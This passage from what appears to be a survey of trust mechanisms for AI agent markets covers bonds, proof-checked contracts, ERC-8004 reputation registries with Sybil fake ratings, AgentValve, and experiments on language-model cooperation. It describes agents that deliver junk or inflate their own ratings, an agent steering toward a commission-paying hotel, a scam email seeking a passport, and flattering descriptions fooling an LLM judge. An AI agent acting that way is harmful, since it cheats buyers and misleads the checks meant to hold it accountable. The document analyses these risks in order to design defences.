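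In simulated database failures, the scheme left 49.8% less uncompensated harm than a system with only permission checks and local repairs. In the example reported in detail, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Blocking actions that the other system allowed accounted for 1,332 units of that reduction, and payouts accounted for the remaining 1,198, or less than half. An ordinary company that held the money and applied the same rules did exactly as well, so the case for a blockchain here is that neither side has to trust such a company.

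The scheme relies on outsiders to challenge false claims. A challenger who must match the claimant's bond breaks even if the chance that the claim is false equals

1/2 + inspection cost / (2 × bond)

If inspecting the records costs $2 and the bond is $10, a challenger needs a better than 60% chance of winning to expect a profit. With a $1 bond, a challenger loses money even when the fraud is obvious. When nobody challenged inflated claims in the simulation, losses rose about fivefold.

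The automatic route also needs records that an outside infrastructure provider has signed or that anyone can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their software with a database, a code repository and an emulator of Amazon's cloud. All of these ran on their own machine, so the tests produced the weaker kind of record, which must go to arbitration.

They estimate that an undisputed claim would cost $278 in network fees on Base, more than a quarter of the maximum payout. That assumes a network price about 4,500 times higher than the one they measured on Base's test network. At the measured price, the same claim would cost about six cents. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues recorded sessions that cost less than a cent on the main network, which suggests that the lower estimate is closer.

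### Proof instead of a judge

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate their approach with a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock controls the agent's tools and holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract.

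In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed. The contract's "expert", a language model with a fixed prompt, then rates the hotel 5, so the agent has to look elsewhere. Later, a scammer asks for the passport by email, but the agent can't send it to an unapproved address. Once the hotels are booked and the visa has arrived, the agent proves both and receives the €300 without needing the family's approval.

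Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is hard, so the Airlock can be less capable than the agent and doesn't need information about the agent's motives. For terms that the parties can state exactly, prevention replaces compensation. The arrangement cost ε then includes writing those terms in a formal language and finding the proofs, though ready-made templates could reduce the work of both.

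The contract still has the evaluator's problems whenever it relies on outside facts. A forged message from the visa office could lead to a valid proof and a wrong payment, and a flattering description could mislead the expert. In the data-cleaning job, an agent could prove that every phone number has the right number of digits, but not that it belongs to the customer.

Ciliberto and colleagues checked their mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They have not yet measured how often agents can find the required proofs in time, or at what cost.

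### The case against deposits

The first objection is that deposits tie up money. If capital costs 10% a year, locking up $91 for one day costs about 2.5 cents, far less than the $1.82 lost to mistaken penalties. The cost becomes serious when money stays locked for months or must cover many jobs at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a bond equal to the maximum payout was enough for isolated failures, and that any extra mostly went unused. But even a bond ten times as large ran out when 16 failures happened together.

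Deposits also keep out newcomers. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) points out that agents start with nothing to pledge and proposes that they stake their reputation instead. But a new agent has no reputation either, and ruining an agent's reputation doesn't compensate the victim.

Pooled insurance deals with both objections better. If 1,000 agents each post $91, they lock up $91,000. An insurer that covers the same agents and expects ten losses of $80 at a time would need only $1,680 to cover the losses about 99.9% of the time, if they are independent. If all the agents run on one model and a bad update makes them fail together, the insurer needs $80,000. Because the agents share each loss, each one still needs a deductible or valuable future business to keep it honest.

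Pools are also vulnerable to fraud. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues warn that a provider who can trigger a violation at will could collect its own reserve before real victims file claims. *AgentCity*, which also funds its pool with a levy on payments, requires a human to approve every payout.

Commercial cover is still limited. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. But large insurers such as AIG and W.R. Berkley are moving to exclude AI liabilities from standard policies, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. Fortune (2025) describes a start-up, AIUC, that bases its insurance on an auditable safety standard for agents.

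The stake can also scale with the value at risk. A seller who can cost the buyer only $4 shouldn't need the same deposit as one with access to a bank account. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) makes a similar point about insurance premiums, since the same model can cause very different losses depending on the customer, the task and the tools it uses. *STAKESURE* would let blockchain users buy enough insurance to cover what they could lose, which would give them a reason to reveal how much is at risk.

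Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, limits risk by capping the total penalties an agent can owe across all its open contracts. The agent's weakest safety test result determines the cap, so a newcomer can start with small jobs and a small stake. The cap shrinks as the test results age, and any change to the model cancels the results.

Pooling and scaling don't help when the terms are vague. In one test by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address. The check reported a violation because the address wasn't on its list of approved recipients. Of the 22 false alarms with the fuller records, 15 occurred because the check couldn't read information in ordinary language, and seven because a rule was open to interpretation.

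Baxi avoids such disputes by allowing only tasks that a program can verify, which rules out most creative and strategic work. For that work, a buyer could still hold part of the payment in escrow until a program confirms, for example, that the work arrived on time and that every cited source exists. The buyer would rely on the seller's reputation for what the program can't check.

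## Identity and reputation registries in use

A buyer needs somewhere to look up a seller's reputation. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries on Ethereum and related blockchains, where an agent from any company can get an identity and collect ratings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in August 2025, and the first registries went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

### Who can write to each registry

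Anyone can register an agent in the identity registry. The owner receives a numbered token that points to a file describing the agent and listing the services where other programs can reach it. Only the owner and any operators the owner appoints can change which file the token points to. The owner can sell the token, and the agent's ratings pass to the buyer because they are tied to its number. The registry clears the payment wallet when the token is sold, and the new owner has to prove control of another one.

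Any blockchain address can rate any agent in the reputation registry, except the addresses of that agent's owner and operators. A rating is a number with up to two labels, such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file with more detail. Reviewers can revoke a rating, but the record remains. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating, and a draft on Ethereum's standards site gives the example of an agent replying to show that it paid a refund.

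The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or an operator asks a particular validator to check a job, and only that validator can answer, with a number from 0 to 100. The validator might rerun the job, check a cryptographic proof or rely on protected hardware. Since the owner picks the validator, a pass from an unknown validator means little. *ERC-8294*, a draft standard for networks of validators, warns that a single validator may take a bribe or collude with the agent. The validation registry is the least finished of the three. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation registries as deployed, and Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for a version on the Filecoin network, says the validation specification is still under revision.

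The standard leaves payments, penalties and the detection of fake ratings to others. It also has no official score. A program can request an average from the reputation registry, but must specify whose ratings to include.

Earlier drafts required an agent to authorise each reviewer when it accepted a job. This kept strangers from posting bad ratings but did not stop owners from authorising their own fake reviewers. The live contracts dropped the requirement, so cheated buyers and rivals who never hired the agent can both post bad ratings without its permission.

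### What the registries contain

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation record on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found no working validation registry on any of the three chains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
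| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The study counted the services that the files declare and did not test whether they work, although the paper's abstract describes them as live. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a page from a commercial tracker, reports that 369 of 2,520 hosts answered successfully in a test on 2 December 2026. The share of registered agents that a buyer could hire is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

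More than half of the agents on Ethereum have no file. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain have one, but 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, share a single template describing an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent". Bulk registration doesn't always mean that one party runs all the agents. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

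ASPERN counted 2.36 million registrations in early December, over four times the October figure that Zhang and colleagues cite, though the two counts may cover different networks. Ten addresses had written 34% of the 912,753 ratings, and 92% of rated agents had ratings from only one address each.

Without the flagged reviewers, about 4% of all registered agents on Ethereum, 1% on BNB Smart Chain and 7% on Base would still have a rating. These shares are all far below the 25% chance of knowing a partner's record that image scoring needs in the running example. Buyers could look for agents with a record, but they would have few to choose from.

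### What a rating means and what it costs

Reviewers can put almost any number in a rating. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 are revenue figures. If raw ratings were averaged, a seller with one score of 60 out of 100 would look twelve times better than a seller with four perfect scores of 5 out of 5. Filtering by label doesn't solve this, because on Ethereum the label "review" covers some scores out of 5 and others out of 100.

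The lack of limits also allows one reviewer to set an agent's average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single extra rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to 0.

Suppose the market only accepts ratings from 0 to 100. An owner who wants to raise the average to τ then needs

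k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more to reach 90, which would cost 2.7 cents on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated that 68% to 88% of agents, depending on the chain, need five or fewer, and that the median agent needs one.

Among agents on Base that had received traceable payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating. This figure measures past income rather than what an attacker would gain, but even a small gain would pay for many ratings. An owner who sells a junk file for $4 could buy nearly 1,500 ratings with the money.

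These attacks work on buyers who average everyone's ratings. The standard includes a warning against this and relies on specialised services to judge which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues found that these services don't exist yet, though a few others, such as Helixa on Base, calculate their own scores from other data.

Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, also include neither a payment nor a task reference, so nothing in them shows that the reviewer ever hired the agent. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that x402 uses. The other 93.8% could include real customers, because a buyer can pay in another way or keep separate wallets for paying and reviewing. Xiong and colleagues therefore go too far in treating that figure as a minimum for the share of reviewers without a real purchase behind their ratings.

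### How reliable the Sybil flags are

A new wallet needs some of its blockchain's own currency to pay network fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first sent this money to each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on back to the original source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source as Sybil identities, even if they were on different blockchains.

This method can flag honest people. Two strangers who buy ether on the same exchange and withdraw it to new wallets may both receive it from the exchange's own wallet. A platform that gives new users a little money for fees would also connect them all to one source. Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step that removes exchange wallets, and they didn't test the method on reviewers whose owners were known.

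The few ratings that cite a payment show how hard it is to interpret a flag. On Base, 770 ratings include a payment proof, and 713 of them come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues conclude that such proofs are not evidence of honesty, since nobody checks them. But they also traced 668 of the proofs to real payments into one marketplace's escrow contract, so at least 611 of the flagged ratings must cite a real payment. Some of these may come from genuine customers whose wallets the same platform funded, and others from owners who hired themselves or reviewers who copied the reference number of someone else's payment.

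The method can also miss fakes. It ignores money that comes from a smart contract, so an owner can fund reviewers through one. In a separate analysis of behaviour, Xiong and colleagues found an operator on Base that had funded 80 wallets this way. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterwards. An owner could also avoid funding reviewers from a common source by withdrawing money from several exchanges.

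The reviewers' behaviour supports the flags in the largest groups. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three-quarters of their scores were exactly 70, and they posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. They are very unlikely to be 20 independent customers.

Coordinated reviewers aren't always trying to promote an agent. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Base, flagged reviewers had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that have no registration file, which few buyers would be able to find. Many of the ratings on Base carry labels such as "trustscore" and "contractrisk". A service that automatically scores every registered agent from several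 of its own wallets would produce much the same pattern. The flags are therefore better evidence that ratings aren't independent than that they are fraudulent, but a buyer who counts 80 ratings as 80 separate opinions is misled in either case.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Use one standard test for whether an agent is active, and hide those that fail it.
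- Give each label a unit and a permitted range.
- Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit how much each reviewer counts. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify.
- Make ratings cost more when they have more influence, for example through a stake that a dishonest reviewer loses.
- Group reviewers by funding source or verified identity, and limit the influence of each group.

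The first two are straightforward and would make the data much more useful, but they wouldn't stop anyone from faking ratings. A median helps only if honest reviewers outnumber fake ones, and 92% of rated agents have a single reviewer, who alone determines the median.

Even if a rating requires a payment, an owner can hire its own agent and get most of the money back, so a fake rating costs only the part that isn't returned. If a marketplace keeps 5% of each $4 job, a fake review of such a job costs the owner 20 cents, about 74 times the current price on Base. Giving larger purchases more weight would raise the cost further. Stakes on ratings would require someone to decide which ratings were dishonest, and that judge would have the same weaknesses as the evaluator of an escrowed job.

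Grouping by funding source would also penalise honest reviewers, unless the market can recognise exchange wallets. Otherwise, thousands of customers of one exchange would share a single capped vote, and their opinions would hardly count. Owners who know the rule could also evade it by spreading their funding over many sources. Grouping by verified identity avoids both problems but requires someone to verify identities.

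*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, combines an agent's records from several chains and halves the score of an agent with only one rating. This rule can fail when ratings are cheap. The reduction disappears at 1,024 ratings, and posting that many on Base costs less than $3. Agents also get a bonus for having a reputation on several chains. The proposal adds penalties that stay on an agent's record, which ERC-8004 lacks, but a designated party has to impose them.

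Combining ratings across chains could also let an owner fake a reputation on the weakest chain and use it everywhere. Xiong and colleagues therefore argue that each chain should first have trustworthy ratings of its own. They found no correlation between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

### Limiting the loss instead of scoring the seller

AgentValve, the payment scheme of Zhang and colleagues, limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with strangers at any moment, without determining which ratings are real.

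Agents in the scheme have trust links to each other, and each link has a capacity. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of links connects them with enough free capacity for the payment. The money goes straight to the seller, and the agents in between don't have to cover a loss. However, the payment reserves capacity on every link it relies on until the buyer gives feedback.

In Zhang and colleagues' example, a cheat controls a group of identities. Only two links lead from honest agents into the group, each with a capacity of 10. The cheat can create more identities and link them to one another with capacities of 1,000, but every payment from an honest buyer to the group must still use one of the two links. The group can therefore never hold more than 20 in unresolved payments from honest buyers.

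If the unit is a dollar and B's identities sell $4 data-cleaning jobs, they can have five jobs open. Each link supports two, with $2 left over, and a fifth payment can split between them. The contract refuses a sixth. What happens next depends on what the buyer of each job reports:

- After a complaint, the $4 of reserved capacity disappears permanently. Five complaints cut the group off completely, after a total loss of $20.
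- After praise, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer gets a new $4 link to the seller.
- If the buyer is neutral or says nothing before a deadline, the capacity becomes free again and nothing else changes.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk didn't change, but under two simple scoring rules it grew in proportion to the number of identities. This follows directly from how the schemes work, so the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof requires.

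The limit restricts how much B can steal at once, but not its total takings. If B first does five honest jobs, the satisfied buyers add $20 in new links and B can then steal $40 at once. Late detection is a bigger problem, because a buyer may notice the junk only after the deadline has freed the capacity for the next victim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes repeated losses possible. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice, but it also ties up honest sellers' capacity for longer. The limit also covers only the payment, so if a buyer pays $4 and gives the agent access to an account holding $80, AgentValve counts only the $4.

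#### Trusted starting points and honest feedback

Anyone can join the network, but someone has to choose the agents that everyone relies on from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues call these agents TrustRoots and assume that they are honest. TrustRoots provide the network's first links and help newcomers join. For example, a new seller can pay a non-refundable $4 fee to get a $4 link from a TrustRoot with room in its budget. If the seller then sends junk for a $4 job and the buyer complains, the seller has gained nothing, because it has to pay another $4 to try again. The fee works like the entry fees discussed earlier, except that it also sets how much a newcomer can steal at first. If a TrustRoot is dishonest or hacked, its links no longer limit the loss to an amount that honest agents chose.

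A malicious buyer could destroy links between honest agents by hiring honest sellers and falsely complaining each time. To do this through other agents' links, it first needs a link from its own side into the honest network, which it can only get by paying an honest seller and praising the work. If chains can have up to six links, each dollar it spends with honest sellers can destroy at most $4 of capacity between honest agents, according to Zhang and colleagues' tightest calculation. The attack costs less than this suggests if a seller refunds the buyer. A buyer can also block capacity without complaining, by leaving one payment open until the deadline and then making another.

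The scheme blocks many honest deals while the network is small. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried to send payments of up to about $12 between random pairs. Even with generous limits on the length and number of chains, only half of the payments went through. For 44% of the payments, no possible combination of links had enough capacity. In larger artificial networks with six links per agent, nearly all payments went through under the same limits. Smaller payments should also succeed more often.

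Approving a payment over a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 in fees on Ethereum, and the feedback costs extra. These fees are acceptable for a $4 job but too high for the five-cent sales that dominate agent payments today. Using a cheaper blockchain would reduce them.

### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

Neither ERC-8004 nor AgentValve identifies the person or company that profits when an agent cheats. A registry entry shows which cryptographic key controls the agent, and its owner can have many keys. Several other approaches try to fill this gap, and they don't all identify the same thing:

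| Approach | What it identifies | After a model update | Cost in privacy | Cost in open access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified owner ("Know Your Agent") | The person or company that owns the agent | Still valid | The verifier learns who the owner is, and others may be able to link the owner's agents | Owners need documents that the verifier accepts |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An agent that Visa has approved | Still valid if the agent keeps its key | Shops can recognise the agent and possibly its customer | Visa decides which agents qualify |
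| Proof of personhood | A unique person, who can stay anonymous | Still valid | Enrolment may require an identity document or a body scan | People who can't or won't enrol are excluded |
| Model fingerprint | The model | No longer matches | Reveals which model a business uses | Anyone can use it in principle, but reliable checks need the provider's help |
| Protected hardware | The program in one running instance | Needs a new certificate | Reveals a code that identifies the program | Owners need suitable hardware and control over where the model runs |

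"Know Your Agent" takes its name from the "know your customer" checks that banks do. A verification company checks who owns an agent and issues a credential the agent can show to others. This comes closest to what the theory of paid commitment requires, because a cheated buyer knows whom to pursue. To stop owners from hiding behind subsidiaries, the verifier would have to record the people behind a company as well as its name.

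Visa's scheme addresses the narrower problem of helping online shops tell legitimate shopping agents from hostile bots. An approved agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, and the shop can check the signature against the key Visa has on record. Visa can withdraw approval from an agent that misbehaves. The scheme protects shops from buyers' agents they don't know, so it wouldn't help a buyer judge whether an unknown data-cleaning agent will deliver the work.

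Proof of personhood is close to the once-in-a-lifetime identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed. World, for example, scans a person's iris to check that they haven't enrolled before. With one certified name per person, an owner couldn't post 80 ratings as 80 different people. But if the proof is anonymous, a victim can't use it to find out whom to sue. An owner could also get around the limit by renting other people's proofs. If proofs rent for $5, a fake reviewer costs at least $5 instead of a fraction of a cent. That protects small jobs much better, but it is a weak defence when an agent has access to a bank account.

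A model's fingerprint changes when the model is updated, so it can reveal a secret swap. But owners who use the same model share a fingerprint, so one who cheats with a popular model can keep using it under a new name without attracting attention.

Only the hardware approach identifies a particular running copy. An owner could give each copy its own key, but nothing stops copies from sharing one. The hardware approach depends on trustworthy hardware makers, and owners who rent a closed model from its provider can't produce the certificate themselves.

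#### Draft standards

Several draft standards would connect such information to ERC-8004. The simplest deals with false claims about names. An agent's file can list any name in the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives readable names to blockchain addresses, so a cheat could list a well-known company's name. *ENSIP-25* (premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the holder of the name publish a matching record with the agent's identifier. A buyer can then check that the file and the record refer to each other. This proves control of the name, but not who holds it or whether they are honest.

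ERC-8107, another draft on Ethereum's site, uses ENS names as identities because a name stays the same when its owner replaces a lost or stolen key. This helps honest owners keep their records, but dishonest ones can still register another name. A third Ethereum draft proposes five kinds of security check that produce a risk score from 0 to 100. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove it passed a check without revealing the underlying data.

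Such proofs could reduce the conflict between privacy and accountability. An owner could show a buyer that a verifier has confirmed its identity and that none of its earlier agents has an unpaid penalty, without revealing who it is. The verifier would reveal the owner's name only if an arbitrator found that the owner had cheated and not paid. Buyers would depend on the verifier to keep accurate records and disclose the name when required, and owners would depend on it not to disclose the name otherwise.

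## Experiments with language models under both mechanisms

The theories so far assume that players competently pursue their own interests or copy those who do. Language models may do neither, so Tewolde and colleagues tested how they behave. Their benchmark, CoopEval, has the same models play the same games under contracts, reputation and two other mechanisms.

### The games and the mechanisms

In each of the four games, everyone does better if all cooperate, but somebody can gain by defecting:

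- Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Each earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.
- Public goods game: this is the three-player game from the section on reputation, with a pool that grows by half. Each player ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- Traveler's Dilemma: two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that amount. Otherwise both get the lower price, plus 2 for the cheaper seller and minus 2 for the other. Undercutting a price of 5 with 4 therefore pays, as does undercutting 4 with 3, and so on down to 2.
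- Trust game: this is the game from the first section, where an investor and a partner earn 10 each if the investor trusts and the partner shares, and 4 each if neither does.

The mechanisms work as follows:

- Contracts: each model drafts a list of payments that depend on what the players do. The players vote on the drafts, and the winner takes effect only if everyone signs it.
- Reputation: a model meets a new partner in each round and sees what that partner did in the last three rounds. A version with fuller histories also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done before.
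- Repetition: a model keeps the same partner and sees their last three rounds.
- Mediation: the players can let a program choose for them. They draft and vote on its rule, which might be to cooperate only if everyone delegates.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash, running the last both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. Under reputation and repetition, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now in use.

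### What the models scored

On CoopEval's scale, 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The table gives the average in each game, the overall average, and the result after better-earning models had spread:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Overall | After better earners spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
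| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, fuller histories** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | Not measured |
| **Reputation, simple histories** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | Not measured |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

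Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated with any regularity. Contracts did best overall, but their lead over reputation varied greatly between games. It was widest in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, where reputation hardly helped. In the trust game, which most resembles paying an unknown seller in advance, reputation with simple histories scored 0.67 and contracts scored 0.78, while repetition scored higher than either.

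For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and, over 1,000 steps, increased the shares of those that earned more. Without a mechanism, this selection removed what little cooperation there was. With contracts, mediation or repetition, it led to almost full cooperation. Much of the difference between these three mechanisms therefore came from weaker models that would not survive in a competitive market.

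This test could not be run for reputation. For the other mechanisms, a fixed table lists what each model earns in every combination of players, so its earnings in any mix can be calculated. No such table exists for reputation, because a model's earnings also depend on how its partners treated others earlier. This gap is important because repetition's score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in the same test. Reputation's score might have risen less. Its highest earner was Qwen, which scored below average under the other three mechanisms, so competition might have favoured a weaker model.

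### Why equal theory gave unequal results

Suppose a game has an equilibrium in which everyone defects, and another outcome that is better for every player. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can sustain the better outcome in equilibrium, so that no player gains by deviating at any stage. Repetition and reputation require a high enough chance of another round. Reputation also requires that players have fuller histories of unlimited length.

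Under the contract in the proof, every cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma collects 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each earns 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 − 2 = 1, and a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 whatever the other player does.

The proof for reputation uses the standing rule, which excuses refusals to help a bad partner. Applying this rule can require tracing partners' histories back to the start, so the proof needs unlimited records. The experiments showed the models only three rounds of history. For that case, Tewolde and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the equilibrium can rely on threats that players might not want to carry out.

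The three-round version still gives models enough reason to cooperate if their partners respond to the record. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that cheats gains 1 point and then loses 1 point per round for at least three rounds. Each further round has an 80% chance of being played, so the expected loss over three rounds is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 points by keeping everything, but the expected loss is about 11.7. The low scores under reputation are therefore due more to how the models used the mechanism than to a lack of incentive.

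A signed contract makes cooperation the best choice even for a model with no information about the other players. Under reputation, cooperation is the best choice only if future partners will reward it, and everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, so a model has to guess which rule the others follow. Uncertainty about other players appeared in 58% of the models' explanations under reputation, a far higher rate than under any other mechanism.

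The models punished bad records but did little to reward good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. If that pattern held in an open market, an agent that reset its identity before every job would be treated better than one that kept a record of cooperating. However, partners lacked a history only in the first round, when everybody was new, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having no history.

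### The effect of longer histories

Tewolde and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with different history lengths and different chances of another round. On the same 0-to-1 scale, reputation scored:

| Rounds of history | Chance of another round | Simple histories | Fuller histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
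| 4 | 80% | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The paper concludes that cooperation was higher when histories were shorter and when future interaction was less likely, though theory predicts the opposite effect for future interaction. The evidence on history length is thin, since two rounds did better than three but four did no worse than three. The paper also suggests that fuller histories do more harm than good, but they did better in two of these five settings, and most of their overall disadvantage comes from the trust game.

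Repetition scored between 0.77 and 0.86 in all five settings, so one round more or less made little difference when the partner was fixed. *The Memory Curse* (2026) covers a wider range in repeated games, from no history to 80 rounds, and concludes that longer recall weakens models' intent to cooperate. A marketplace may therefore do better to give agents a short verdict on a seller than a long log of its past deals, though the program that produces the verdict may need the full log.

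### How well the models wrote contracts

A contract helps only if it is well drafted and everyone signs it. In the public goods game, 94% of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as did 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The trust game was harder because its two roles have different payoffs. Claude's drafts met this standard there 83% of the time, compared with only 50% to 67% for the other models.

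The voting stage made up for many bad proposals because the group often needed only one good one. In most settings, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players then signed the winning contract even more often. Mediation scored lower than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have benefited them.

The contracts didn't always divide the gains fairly. In the public goods game, Claude earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen earned 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had fully cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts, although its result varied widely between the three runs. An owner whose agent signs such contracts could lose money even if everyone honors them.

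### What the comparison leaves out

CoopEval's contracts cost nothing to arrange, and the software enforces them perfectly. Players can't fake commitment, because they can't avoid the payment once they have signed.

Accounting for these omissions could erase much of the contracts' lead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players earned 1.84 points with contracts and 1.41 with simple reputations. If behaviour stayed the same, a fee of 0.44 points per player would eliminate the difference, and a fee of 0.08 would make contracts yield less than repetition. If enforcement is weak and a cheat loses the 2 points in the example above only half the time, cheating and cooperating earn the same.

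The test conditions also favored reputation in some ways, since every history was true and complete, and nobody could discard an identity, create false ones or buy a good record. But the models couldn't choose their partners or refuse to play, which removes much of the practical use of a reputation. A buyer who sees a bad record can normally go to another seller, while a model in this test could respond only by defecting, which added another defection to its own record. A market designer therefore can't use the experiment to decide which mechanism is cheaper or more reliable. It does show that models can handle a clear, enforceable contract much more easily than a set of raw histories.

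Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. The ranking reversed in this game. Out of a possible 5 points each, players averaged 4.96 with simple reputations, 4.33 with contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. GPT-4o and Qwen had particular trouble with the contracts. When players only need reassurance that others will cooperate, a contract may add little besides complexity.

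### Gossip among self-interested agents

Reputation did much better in experiments where agents could comment publicly on each other. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had nine agents play 36 rounds of the donation game, with b = 5 and c = 1. Every pair met once, and each agent was a donor four times. After each meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The prompt described each agent as self-interested, rational and far-sighted.

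In the main test, the prompt said that the game would never end and that each round was worth 99% of the one before. In another version, it said that the game would stop after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors helped:

| Model | No gossip, endless game | Gossip, endless game | Gossip, known end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% |
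| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Averaged over the eight models, gossip raised cooperation from about 6% to 86% in the endless game. The last column helps to explain why. If everyone knows which round is last, a selfish donor has no reason to help in that round, so none in the round before, and so on back to the start. The four reasoning models, in the bottom half of the table, behaved almost exactly this way when the end was known. In the endless game, they seem to have helped because a good reputation would benefit them later. GPT-4o mini helped nearly as often when the end was known, so its cooperation is weaker evidence that reputation works.

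Zhu and colleagues prove that gossip can sustain cooperation if the next round is worth at least c/b as much as the present one. The reasoning is the same as for image scoring, with the weight of the future in place of the chance of knowing a partner's score. With b = 5 and c = 1, the next round needs to be worth only 20% as much, so 99% is far more than enough. The proof assumes that recipients report truthfully. In this game they gain nothing by either lying or telling the truth, but a seller that reviews its competitors would have a reason to lie.

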